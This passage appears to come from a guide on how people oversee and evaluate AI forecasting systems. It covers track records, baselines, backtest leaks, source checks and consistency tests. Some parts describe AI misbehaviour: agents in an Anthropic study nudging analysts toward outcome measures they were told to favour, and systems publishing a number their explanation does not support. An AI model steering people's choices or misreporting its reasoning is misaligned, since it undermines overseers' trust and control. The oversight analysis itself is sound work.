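Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report newer and more encouraging evidence in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They work for FutureSearch, so they have the opposite interest. Their system searched the web for background and drafted 14,073 questions. Other AI agents then checked whether each draft was ambiguous or trivial and whether anyone could settle it. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions were left. An expert checked a sample of 100 by hand, and the researchers estimate from it that about 4% were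 unusable, compared with about 8% of the human-written questions on Metaculus. The sample is too small to show that the AI was better. Outside forecasters who rated 149 of the questions accepted about 75%, and called 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% flawed.

FutureSearch's system looked things up and threw away nine drafts in ten, which is a likelier reason for the contrast with Adler's results than the difference in topics. Better models can't explain the contrast, because FutureSearch's system wrote its questions slightly earlier. An overseer can similarly ask for many drafts and have a second AI look for flaws in them, such as a way that "colds have halved" could resolve "yes" while people were as ill as ever.

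These checks do not show that a question is useful. Bosse and colleagues did not make relevance to decisions a main aim, and note that it depends on who is deciding. Zhang and Coston came closer to testing it when they asked eleven models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare and other fields. A child-welfare agency needs to know what would happen to a child if it did not step in. Its records can mislead, because children it helped may have been safe only because of that help. Without a hint, the six older models never corrected for this in child welfare, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers. In another 57%, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not correct for it. When the prompt explained the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions, the newer models almost always corrected for it. So an overseer should tell the AI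 what the decision is, as well as what to forecast.

People may not notice when an AI has picked the wrong target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour particular outcome measures. Of the expert analysts working with these agents, 92% chose the measure their agent favoured. As a precaution, overseers could write down the outcomes they care about before they see the AI's suggestions.

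AI can still add to that list, perhaps by pointing out that colds trigger asthma attacks, which the donor had forgotten. But the donor has to decide whether sparing a hundred adults a week of sniffles matters more than keeping one infant out of hospital. Suppose that, according to a reliable causal forecast, the $1 million gift would raise the chance of halving colds by a tenth of a percentage point. For a donor who cares about nothing else, the gift is worthwhile only if halving colds would be worth more than $1 billion. An AI could estimate the medical bills and lost working days, and might even guess from past donations what figure the donor would choose, but the donor would still have to decide whether to accept that figure.

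## Reading a forecaster's track record

Suppose a vendor offers a company's merger team an AI forecaster with "a Brier score of 0.08 on 400 resolved questions". (The vendor and its numbers are invented, here and below.) That score is better than the 0.25 that constant 50% guesses would earn, but the team can't tell from it whether the system forecasts mergers well. The team's overseer should find out which questions the system answered and how many, what a simple baseline would have scored on them, how old the record is, which version of the system produced it, and who chose what to publish. If the vendor tested the system on past events, the overseer also has to ask whether it had access to the outcomes.

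### Which questions

Some questions are nearly settled by the time a forecaster sees them. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If an event has a 3% chance and a forecaster gives it 3%, the expected squared gap is only 0.03. The vendor's 0.08 could come from 310 questions like that and 90 on which the system did no better than a coin toss.

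The subjects a track record covers also matter. A record from the prediction market Kalshi may mostly concern sport, which dominates trading there according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026). On Polymarket, 42.5% of markets fell into the category "Other", which includes celebrity events and internet memes.

The choice of questions can reverse a result. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the researchers built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system scored 0.085 without seeing market prices, which was better than the prices' score of 0.096. The researchers then assembled a harder set of questions about politics, economics and technology, leaving out sport and weather. On that set the system scored 0.126, which was worse than the market's 0.111.

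There is much more evidence on how accuracy varies by subject for human crowds than for AI. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subjects over ten years. They published the study in PNAS in 2026, after a preprint titled *The knowability of the future*. Its main result, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is that the forecasts were well calibrated overall.

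The overall figure hides errors in some of the subjects that matter most. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an account of the study, the crowds overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. Such errors can cancel out. Suppose the crowds give each of 1,000 events a 60% chance, and half the events are about conflicts and half about elections. If 50% of the conflict events and 70% of the election events happen, the overall rate is 60%, which matches the forecasts even though they are ten percentage points off in each subject.

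An AI forecaster that relies on market prices could inherit these biases, so an overseer should ask for its record by subject. But splitting the record leaves fewer forecasts on each subject. If only 33 of the vendor's 70% forecasts concern mergers, anywhere from 54% to 86% of those events could easily happen even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

### What a simple rival would have scored

If 90% of the mergers in the vendor's record closed on time, someone who said 90% every time would have scored 0.09. The system's 0.08 would improve on that by only 0.01.

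Where a prediction market exists, its price is usually a much harder baseline to beat. A system that can see the price can also score well just by repeating it. Those forecasts are accurate, but the skill belongs to the people whose bets set the price. Repeating prices won't help the system forecast a merger that nobody is betting on.

ForecastBench gives participants a price for every market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that a participant who simply submitted that price as their forecast would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always guessing 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price accounted for nearly all their apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

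In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the price they were shown. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, 437 entries were clearly worse than the price, and two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, appeared to beat it. The correction matters because luck alone would produce about two such results if the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse were all exactly as accurate as the price.

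Dominus argues that it is fair to judge those two without the correction because others had publicly singled them out before Dominus ran the tests. Without it, both beat the price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The argument is reasonable because Dominus did not pick them for their results, but the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 in Brier score comes from only 57 questions.

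Dominus used ForecastBench's public forecasts and scoring code. Working through the benchmark's formula by hand is easy and gives the superforecasters 75.58, which matches the 75.6 shown on the leaderboard. This supports Dominus's account of the scoring but doesn't confirm the count of 442, which depends on 423,396 separate forecasts. Alur and colleagues had found a similar pattern in older data. The best AI system in *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scored 0.109 on market questions and would have scored 0.096 by repeating the price in its prompt.

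Alur and colleagues also separated what their own system gained from prices and from search.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model and search | 0.085 |
| Language model, search and market price | 0.075 |

The model made the price less accurate when it couldn't search. With search, its forecasts were more accurate than the price, even though it hadn't seen the price. This suggests real skill, although the test covered only 76 questions about past events.

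A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can also be useful. On the harder set of questions, combining the Bridgewater system's forecasts with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the prices lacked. An overseer who already has a market price should ask whether adding the AI's forecast improves it. Where there is no market, the overseer should ask for a test with prices hidden, both by removing them from the prompt and by blocking market websites. A resemblance between forecasts and prices doesn't prove that the AI relied on the prices, because two good forecasters will often agree.

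### How many questions it takes

The vendor's system leads the 90% rule by 0.01, but a lead that small could easily be luck. To check, the overseer can compare the two forecasters question by question, subtracting one squared gap from the other. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% and the other 50% for an event whose true chance is 50%. The first does better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 0.10, a reasonable figure for two forecasters who often disagree by about ten points.

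If *s* is that standard deviation and *d* is the true gap in Brier score, the number of questions needed is about

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table uses *s* = 0.10.

| True gap in Brier score | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 30 |
| 0.017 | about 270 |
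| 0.01 | about 780 |
| 0.005 | about 3,100 |

With 400 questions, the merger team would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.01. Good Judgment compared its superforecasters with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, which is enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 0.07 or larger, nearly five times the gap it reported.

The superforecasters' lead over the market price is about 0.017. With 57 questions and *s* = 0.10, a test would detect a true gap of that size only a quarter of the time. It would also exaggerate the gap whenever it detected it, because a measured gap must be at least 0.026 to be significant. For the superforecasters, *s* seems to be smaller, about 0.065 judging by Dominus's margin of error, but a test would still need about 115 questions to detect the gap reliably.

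The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. The 1,610 questions in the harder set from Alur and colleagues come from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so it is safer to count them as 322. Different markets can also be related, as when a single polling error affects every Senate race. If 270 questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 73 independent questions.

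Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. If a town has a 1% chance of flooding each year, it would take roughly 780 yearly forecasts, with about eight floods among them, to detect the 0.0004 gap in average score between forecasting 1% and forecasting 3%. Collecting those forecasts from one town would take 780 years. Pooling 78 towns would reduce that to ten years, but only if the towns didn't flood together in the same wet winters.

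By the time anyone can score a forecast of a distant event, such as the colds forecast, the system that made it will be long out of date. Old human forecasts are an alternative source of evidence, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 prediction that said "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but never defined "reliable".

Even precise long-range questions can be a poor test of forecasters if they are too hard or too easy. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recommends moderately difficult questions about things that change slowly, such as national borders or the spread of nuclear weapons. Naming the US president 25 years ahead is too hard, and seeing that North Korea was a greater proliferation risk than Iceland was too easy. For rare or distant events, then, an overseer will seldom have a long enough record to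 choose between two good forecasters, and shouldn't treat a small lead on the leaderboard as decisive.

### How old the record is, and which version earned it

A forecaster's score can change even when the forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all those forecasts on one day in July 2024. As Dominus explains, the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and newer questions had made the pool harder. The superforecasters' lead over the market in Brier score stayed the same. An overseer should therefore look at the gap between two forecasters on the same questions rather than compare indexes from different dates.

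The system may also have changed, since its maker can replace the language model, the search tools or the research procedure overnight. If 360 of the vendor's 400 forecasts came from last year's model, the merger team has only 40 from the system it would be buying. The older forecasts are still some evidence of the vendor's competence, and newer models tend to forecast better. But an update can also break the tool that opens regulators' filings, for example.

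Running both versions for a while on questions that are still open is a better way to fill the gap than running the new version on the old questions. A newer model has usually been trained on more recent text, which may include how those mergers ended. If the two versions mostly agree, so that *s* is only 0.03, about 70 open questions are enough to detect that the new version is worse by 0.01.

### Who chose what to publish

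Astral Codex Ten mentions a start-up founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. In a fair market, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, however the trader sizes the bets, because fair bets leave expected wealth unchanged. The result would be very strong evidence of skill if the trader had been chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence if the trader came to attention because of the win, since one such success would be unsurprising if tens of thousands of people had tried. A trader can also make money from a few badly priced contracts without being accurate on questions that someone else picks.

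A vendor can produce a milder version of the same illusion by testing 20 systems and advertising the best. Suppose all 20 are exactly as good as the baseline and their results are independent. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

The merger team should ask the vendor for every forecast it has made, with dates, including those from abandoned versions. It should also check for gaps, because a system can improve its average by skipping hard questions. ForecastBench discourages this by requiring leaderboard entrants to answer 95% of the questions and scoring each missing answer as a forecast of 50%. The most convincing record is one that someone other than the vendor stored before the outcomes were known.

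### Whether the system already knew the answer

Live forecasts take time to resolve, so builders often test their systems on past events, a method called backtesting. The system is supposed to forecast as if it were still, say, July 2024. If information from after that date reaches it, the test has a leak, and the score will partly reflect memory or research instead of forecasting skill.

Search is one source of leaks. Alur and colleagues give the example of asking, as if in July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December. An ordinary search for "Google stock price analysis" might return an article reporting that it did. Telling the search engine to exclude later articles doesn't fully solve this, because it is hard to tell when a web page first appeared or last changed.

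Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained a leak. One forecast may use many results. With 20 results per forecast and leaks scattered at random, 28% of forecasts would include at least one. Real leaks probably cluster on fewer questions, so the share would be lower. To find leaks, the researchers had a language model flag suspicious results, then checked 502 results by hand. Only 16 of the 81 flagged results were real leaks. The researchers consider unflagged results fairly safe, since 412 of 421 were clean, but the other 9 made up more than a third of the leaks in the sample. Alur and colleagues also calculated the score with all flagged forecasts removed. An overseer can ask for the same, but should expect some leaks to remain.

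A model may also remember outcomes from its training, and blocking search does not prevent this. *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper by Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), offers a way to detect it. One prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005, along with the latest US interest rate, growth and inflation figures. The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using anything else it knows about the world after May 2002. A second prompt contains the same figures but gives a date well after the model's release. A model that obeys the instruction should give similar answers to both. If the answers differ, it is probably drawing on what it remembers of 2005 and 2006.

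The second test allows the model to use the information it has up to May 2005. Even a model that ignores the outcome may draw on speeches and policy debates from that spring, but it will have much less information about the months after its own release. Its backtest could therefore look better than its future forecasts even if it doesn't use the answer. The second test can isolate this problem only if the model has passed the first.

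None of the models that Eliseev and Seleznev tried, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, passed either test. A difference in answers might not always come from a leak, since a model could reasonably predict that a central bank would behave differently decades later. Passing doesn't rule out a leak either. Newer models may do better, and repeating the tests on them is easy, but the surest remedy is to score only forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome.

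### Whether someone ignorant could pass

A long record of live forecasts can still mislead an overseer who looks only at calibration. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), the economists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. If a weather forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing at random between nearby probabilities, in a way that corrects past errors. The forecasts will then almost certainly be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

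Alvaro Sandroni extended this far beyond calibration in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003). His result covers any test that uses only one forecaster's predictions and the outcomes, and that ends after a fixed number of predictions. Sandroni proved that if someone who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time by choosing forecasts at random in the right way, however the outcomes are produced.

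The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature was generating the outcomes, stating the true probabilities would be a good enough reply. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster with a good reply to each of nature's strategies also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them.

Comparing forecasters makes this trick much harder. In *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein considered two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Their test favours whoever gave the higher probability to the whole series of outcomes. They proved that, after enough forecasts, the test will very probably identify the informed forecaster unless the other one's forecasts were nearly as good.

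Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different comparison in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008). They group events by the combination of forecasts they received and check each forecaster's calibration within each group. In the scoring example at the start, the rival who always said 40% was perfectly calibrated overall. But both events to which the AI gave 70% or more happened, and none of the other three did, so the rival's 40% was wrong in both groups. Five events are far too few to judge a forecaster, but the same check works on several hundred. Feinberg and Stewart proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, and that an ignorant one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

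These results give overseers another reason to treat good calibration as weak evidence on its own, besides the fact that a builder can easily correct it with a formula. They don't show that AI forecasters with good records are ignorant. The proofs concern a forecaster who deliberately randomises to pass a test, and some of the strategies would be very hard to compute.

Comparing forecasters has a limit too, because the better of two may still be bad. The merger team can guard against this by looking at the cases where the forecasts from the vendor's system were furthest from the base rate. Suppose the system gave each of forty mergers a 60% chance of closing on time, when the base rate was 90%, and 25 did. The base rate implied 36 and the system's forecasts implied 24, so the system was clearly using information about those mergers that the base rate left out.

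## Checking a forecast's sources and consistency before the outcome is known

A donor can check the AI's 7% forecast for colds before 2040, starting with its 212 sources. Checking them all would take nearly 18 hours at five minutes each, and most probably made little difference to the 7%, so it makes more sense to find the few claims that matter most and check those properly. The donor can also compare the 7% with the system's forecasts for related questions, because forecasts that contradict each other cannot all be right.

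### Finding the claims that matter

The system gave five main reasons for its 7%, and the donor can ask, for each one, what the forecast would be if that reason were false. Suppose the forecast rises to 12% when the AI is told to assume that a national survey will count colds reliably, but barely changes when it is told to assume that people will happily use a nasal spray. It is then worth spending an afternoon checking the claim about counting colds, but not the one about sprays.

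Removing a claim is a better test than asking the AI to imagine that it is false. The overseer saves the material the system collected, deletes the claim and every passage that repeats it, turns off search so that the system can't find it again, and reruns the forecast. (The model may still remember the claim from its training.)

Both versions need several runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7, which could easily hide the effect of the claim. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.

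A forecast may also stay the same after a claim is removed because another claim supports the same conclusion. The 200 viruses and the fifty years of failed vaccines both suggest that colds are hard to prevent. Removing either might barely change the forecast, even if removing both would change it a lot, so it helps to delete related claims together as well as one at a time.

### Three articles, one source

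The next step is to trace each important claim back to someone who saw the event, wrote the document or collected the data. In an invented example, an AI forecaster gives a 75% chance that a company will withdraw from a planned merger. Companies withdraw from 10% of similar mergers, but three newspapers have reported that this company's board has doubts. Each report is three times as likely if the company is going to withdraw as if it isn't.

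If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, then 9:9, then 27:9. The probability rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%. But if all three newspapers relied on the same anonymous banker, their reports count as only one, and the probability should be 25%.

Signs of a shared source include the same quotation, the same unusual figure or the same mistake. The second and third newspapers may still have made some checks of their own, so their reports can add some evidence. If each of those reports is worth a factor of 1.5, the probability is 43%. The factor of 3 for the first report also needs checking. If the banker would spread the rumour whether or not it was true, his report provides no evidence, and the probability should stay at 10%.

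An AI system could also double-count within its own research. If three subagents find the same article and each reports it separately, the model that produces the final number may treat them as three findings. (Several AIs that read the same articles could all make this mistake.)

### What news does to AI forecasts

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 150 questions about events in 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. News improved the models' average Brier score on sport from 0.32 to 0.24 but worsened it on entertainment from 0.27 to 0.31. The researchers describe three ways in which news led a model from a right answer to a wrong one:

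- **Rumour anchoring.** A model correctly answered that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. It changed its answer after reading headlines that an increase was likely, although no such tariff was yet in force.
- **Recency bias.** A model correctly answered that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on 13 June. Headlines about record highs changed its answer to yes.
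- **Definition drift.** Asked whether applications to MATS would open in March, a model first took MATS to be an academic programme, which was correct. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model switched to that.

With only 25 questions per subject, some of the differences in score may be luck. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, also did better than the others, with news improving its Brier score in all six subjects except entertainment. Later models may therefore make these mistakes less often, but an overseer can check for each mistake quickly. For a rumour, the overseer can ask what still has to happen before the deadline and how long it usually takes. For a definition, the overseer need only open the source and see what it is about.

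The easiest way to spot recency bias is to compare the forecast with a base rate, such as how often the index has risen that far over periods as long as the time remaining. Base rates can be hard to beat. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compared simple forecasting programs on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions. One that relied mainly on how often a data series had risen in the past had an average Brier score of 0.1841 (lower is better), and one that also searched a fixed store of evidence scored 0.1848. Neither could search the live web, so this isn't a fair test of the best AI forecasters.

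Another option is to warn the model, as a prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) does, that most questions of this kind resolve "no" and that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The second claim is too strong, since newspapers do write more about mergers that are in trouble, but it discourages the mistake in the tariff example.

Low-quality sources also cause problems for working systems. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. One said a bot gave too much weight to biased sources, and another said models skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. A third builder's worst failure came when a bot misread a foreign-language website.

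These are accounts of accidents, and Karkar and Chopra used real news, so neither study shows how easily someone could deliberately mislead an AI forecaster. An overseer can test this by adding an invented article from an unknown website to a private copy of the research. If the merger forecast then jumps by 20 points, the system gives too much weight to unknown sources.

### How well people judge sources

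Expertise in a subject does not guarantee skill at judging websites. In a study published in 2019, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar sites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where easily faked features, such as an official-looking logo, often misled them. The fact-checkers quickly left the site and opened new tabs to see what others said about it, a technique called lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in much less time.

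An overseer can check an AI's sources by reading laterally, which means searching for information about the publication and the author and finding the original document. This is better than relying on the article itself or the AI's summary of it, since both are poor guides to whether the article is reliable. Short courses can teach students to read laterally, but there is much less evidence on how long the habit lasts or whether it carries over to checking an AI's research.

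Knowing the subject still helps catch some mistakes. Anyone who had applied to MATS would have noticed at once that the source was about a trucking show, while a careful fact-checker who didn't know the program might have confirmed that the show was real and its website reliable without noticing the mistake.

People also have to decide which forecasts to check. Some of the builders whom Dhawka and colleagues interviewed looked at a bot's reasoning mainly when its forecast seemed odd or was far from other people's. This saves time and catches some large errors, but it can miss forecasts that look ordinary but rest on a false report. Also checking a few forecasts at random would catch some of these.

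### Forecasts that contradict each other

A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The table gives four checks, using invented forecasts for a merger due to close by 31 March.

| Check | The AI's forecasts | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Closes by 31 March: 70%. Does not close by then: 40% | The two must add up to 100% |
| Conjunctions | Closes by 31 March: 70%. Regulator imposes conditions: 50%. Both: 55% | "Both" must be between 20% and 50% |
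| Deadlines | Closes by 31 March: 70%. Closes by 30 June: 65% | The later deadline must be at least as likely |
| Total probability | Closes by 31 March: 70%. Regulator sends a letter: 25%. Closes on time with a letter: 28%. Closes on time without one: 95% | The overall forecast must be 78% |

The last check uses the law of total probability, under which an overall forecast must equal the average of the forecasts for each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Here that average is 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 95%, or about 78%. A forecast of 84% for a merger without a letter would have made it 70%.

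Incoherent forecasts can cost money. Suppose an AI gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, and its owner will bet at those odds. Someone could sell the owner a 60-cent bet on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

These checks depend on how the questions are worded. "The regulator blocks the merger by 31 March" and "the merger closes by 31 March" could both be false, because the companies may need more time, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. The deadline rule may not apply either if "halve by 2040" means that the rate of colds in 2040 itself is half its old level. The forecast for 2040 could then properly be lower than the one for 2035, since colds might fall and then rise again.

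Forecasts can also pass a consistency check and still look strange. If the AI gave a 6% chance that colds would be halved at some point by 2035 and a 7% chance by 2040, the two forecasts would be coherent. But they would imply that if the project had not succeeded by 2035, it would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding in the next five years. That is hard to reconcile with the system's assessment that the timetable is tight, and the donor should ask about it.

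### How often AI forecasts fail these checks

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed in 2023 that people could use consistency checks to evaluate AI systems whose answers they couldn't verify. GPT-4 broke simple rules in their tests, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ten checks, and counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event and its complement a total of 110%. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the complement check 58% of the time. It failed 27% of the time on pairs in which one event implies the other, such as something happening by an earlier deadline and by a later one.

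Newer systems still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening should have summed to 100%, but the sums were off by roughly 22 percentage points (root mean square).

The best recent models do much better on small, self-contained problems. Potash (*Latent Coherence*, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records and tested whether their probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model had to use a news source's past reports to judge whether the source was careful, and then judge whether its latest claim was true. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 departed from the law by less than 2 percentage points on average. The least coherent model, Claude Haiku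 5.5, departed from it by the equivalent of about 9 points for a forecast near 50%. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible cases added up to 100%.

An overseer can test a model's consistency more strictly by asking related questions in separate chats than by asking them in a single chat. In a single chat, a model that has just answered 70% can give 30% for the complement by subtraction, which doesn't show whether the 70% was any good. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models related ForecastBench questions both ways. They also found that language models generally break the rules for updating on evidence, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code.

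### What a contradiction reveals

Incoherence is a useful warning sign. In all seven models that Potash tested, larger contradictions went with larger errors. When a model's overall answer clearly disagreed with its answers for the separate cases, its average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they agreed. This follows partly from logic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

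When a model's overall answer contradicts the figure calculated from its answers for separate cases, the contradiction doesn't show which one to change. When Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly contradicted itself, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the overall answer had the smaller average error. Asking again helps if the contradiction comes from random variation between answers, as it mostly did with GLM 5.3, but Gemini's contradictions tended to persist however Potash worded the question.

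Consistent forecasts can therefore still be inaccurate. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan and colleagues compared several repairs, and the table shows how each changed the average Brier score.

| Repair | Contradictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads the forecasts and the reasons for them | Down 82–90% | 9.3% better |
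| Average of ten runs | Down 42–53% | 6.6% better |
| Smallest changes that make the forecasts coherent | All removed | 2.8% better |
| Untrained model reconciles the forecasts | All removed | 4.0% worse |

When the trained model saw the forecasts without the reasons for them, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. An overseer who finds a contradiction should also read the reasons for both forecasts. If the AI gives the merger a 70% chance of closing by March but only 65% by June, perhaps only one of the two searches found the regulator's letter.

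A coherent forecaster can still be wrong. Someone who answers 50% to every question will pass the complement check and several others. An AI that has never seen the regulator's letter can give the merger a 70% chance of closing on time and a 30% chance of being late. Those forecasts are coherent, since they add up to 100%, but the right ones are 28% and 72%.

Some consistency checks are better evidence of accuracy than others. Paleka and colleagues compared models' coherence with their Brier scores on two sets of questions. Models that did better on a check of conditional forecasts, which requires P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) to equal P(*A* and *B*), were usually more accurate, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on one measure. For a check that P(*A*) and P(not *A*) sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. These were 2024 models, and better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate,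 so the link may not hold among today's best systems. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training made language models more coherent. As more builders train for coherence, passing these checks will be weaker evidence of accuracy.

### Whether a forecast moves too much

An AI forecaster may revise its number every day, with a plausible reason each time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a way to test whether such revisions are too large without judging the news behind them. For each forecast, the overseer squares every change, including the final jump to 0 or 100%, and adds up the squares. If the forecaster updates correctly and starts at a probability of *p*, the expected total is

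*p*(1 − *p*).

For a forecast that starts at 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If no news arrives before the outcome, the forecast has a 30% chance of jumping to 100%, a squared change of 0.7² = 0.49, and a 70% chance of falling to 0%, a squared change of 0.3² = 0.09. The average squared change is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

If news arrives halfway and is equally likely to move the forecast to 60% or to 0%, the first change adds 0.09 either way. Half the time the forecast moves to 60%, and resolving it then adds another 0.24 on average. The expected total is 0.09 + 0.12, which is 0.21 again.

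The total is the same because a good forecaster can't predict whether its forecast will next go up or down. If an AI forecasting 30% expected tomorrow's news to raise its forecast to 40% on average, it should already be forecasting 40%.

A single forecast seldom proves that the forecaster is updating incorrectly. If a forecast goes from 30% to 60%, 20%, 70% and finally 0%, its squared changes add up to 0.99, nearly five times the expected total. But by Augenblick and Rabin's cautious formula, the total would have to exceed about 2.5 before an overseer could reject correct updating at the 5% level. Averages over many forecasts are much more informative, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the forecasts' combined total is at least 3, which would take about 15 forecasts that start at 30%.

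They applied the test to forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical questions and found that the forecasts moved 20% too much. After they removed rapid fluctuations, prices on a large sports-betting market moved by about the right amount.

An average well above 0.21 suggests overreaction, but the overseer should rule out two other causes. One is random variation between runs. If an AI's answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each daily rerun adds about 0.005 to the total, so forty reruns add 0.2, which nearly doubles the expected movement even if the AI interprets all the news correctly. Averaging five runs a day would cut the extra movement to about 0.04. The other is an inaccurate first forecast. If events first forecast at 30% happen half the time, the average will be 0.29 even if the forecasts never change before the outcome.

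Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment. The test covers only how the forecast moves, so a forecaster who misses relevant evidence by never reading regulators' letters can still pass. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the result. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so an overseer with enough forecasts could apply the test separately to minor and major news.

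In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B overreacted to recent values when it forecast a data series, much as people do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) ruled out the opposite problem, that models clung to their earlier beliefs when given experimental results.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) found that models reasoning without new evidence drifted further in the direction they already leaned. This happened in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. On forecasting questions, a starting belief 30 points higher predicted an extra rise of about one point per step. Stronger drift went with worse Brier scores, and telling the models to think critically made little difference on average. The study tested older models such as GPT-4o and used another AI to judge how confident each step sounded.

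An AI may revise its forecasts too much or too little in response to news, so an overseer needs to test the system in use. While the questions are still open, the overseer can compare the system's revisions with those of human forecasters who saw the same news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses this method, which is only as reliable as the human forecasters are.

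### Whether the explanation produced the number

An AI's explanation can be true and sensible without describing how it reached its forecast. If a system pools several forecasts, the model that writes the explanation may be explaining its own forecast of 12% when the system publishes 7%. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that even a single system can submit a forecast that differs from the probability it recorded at the end of its research.

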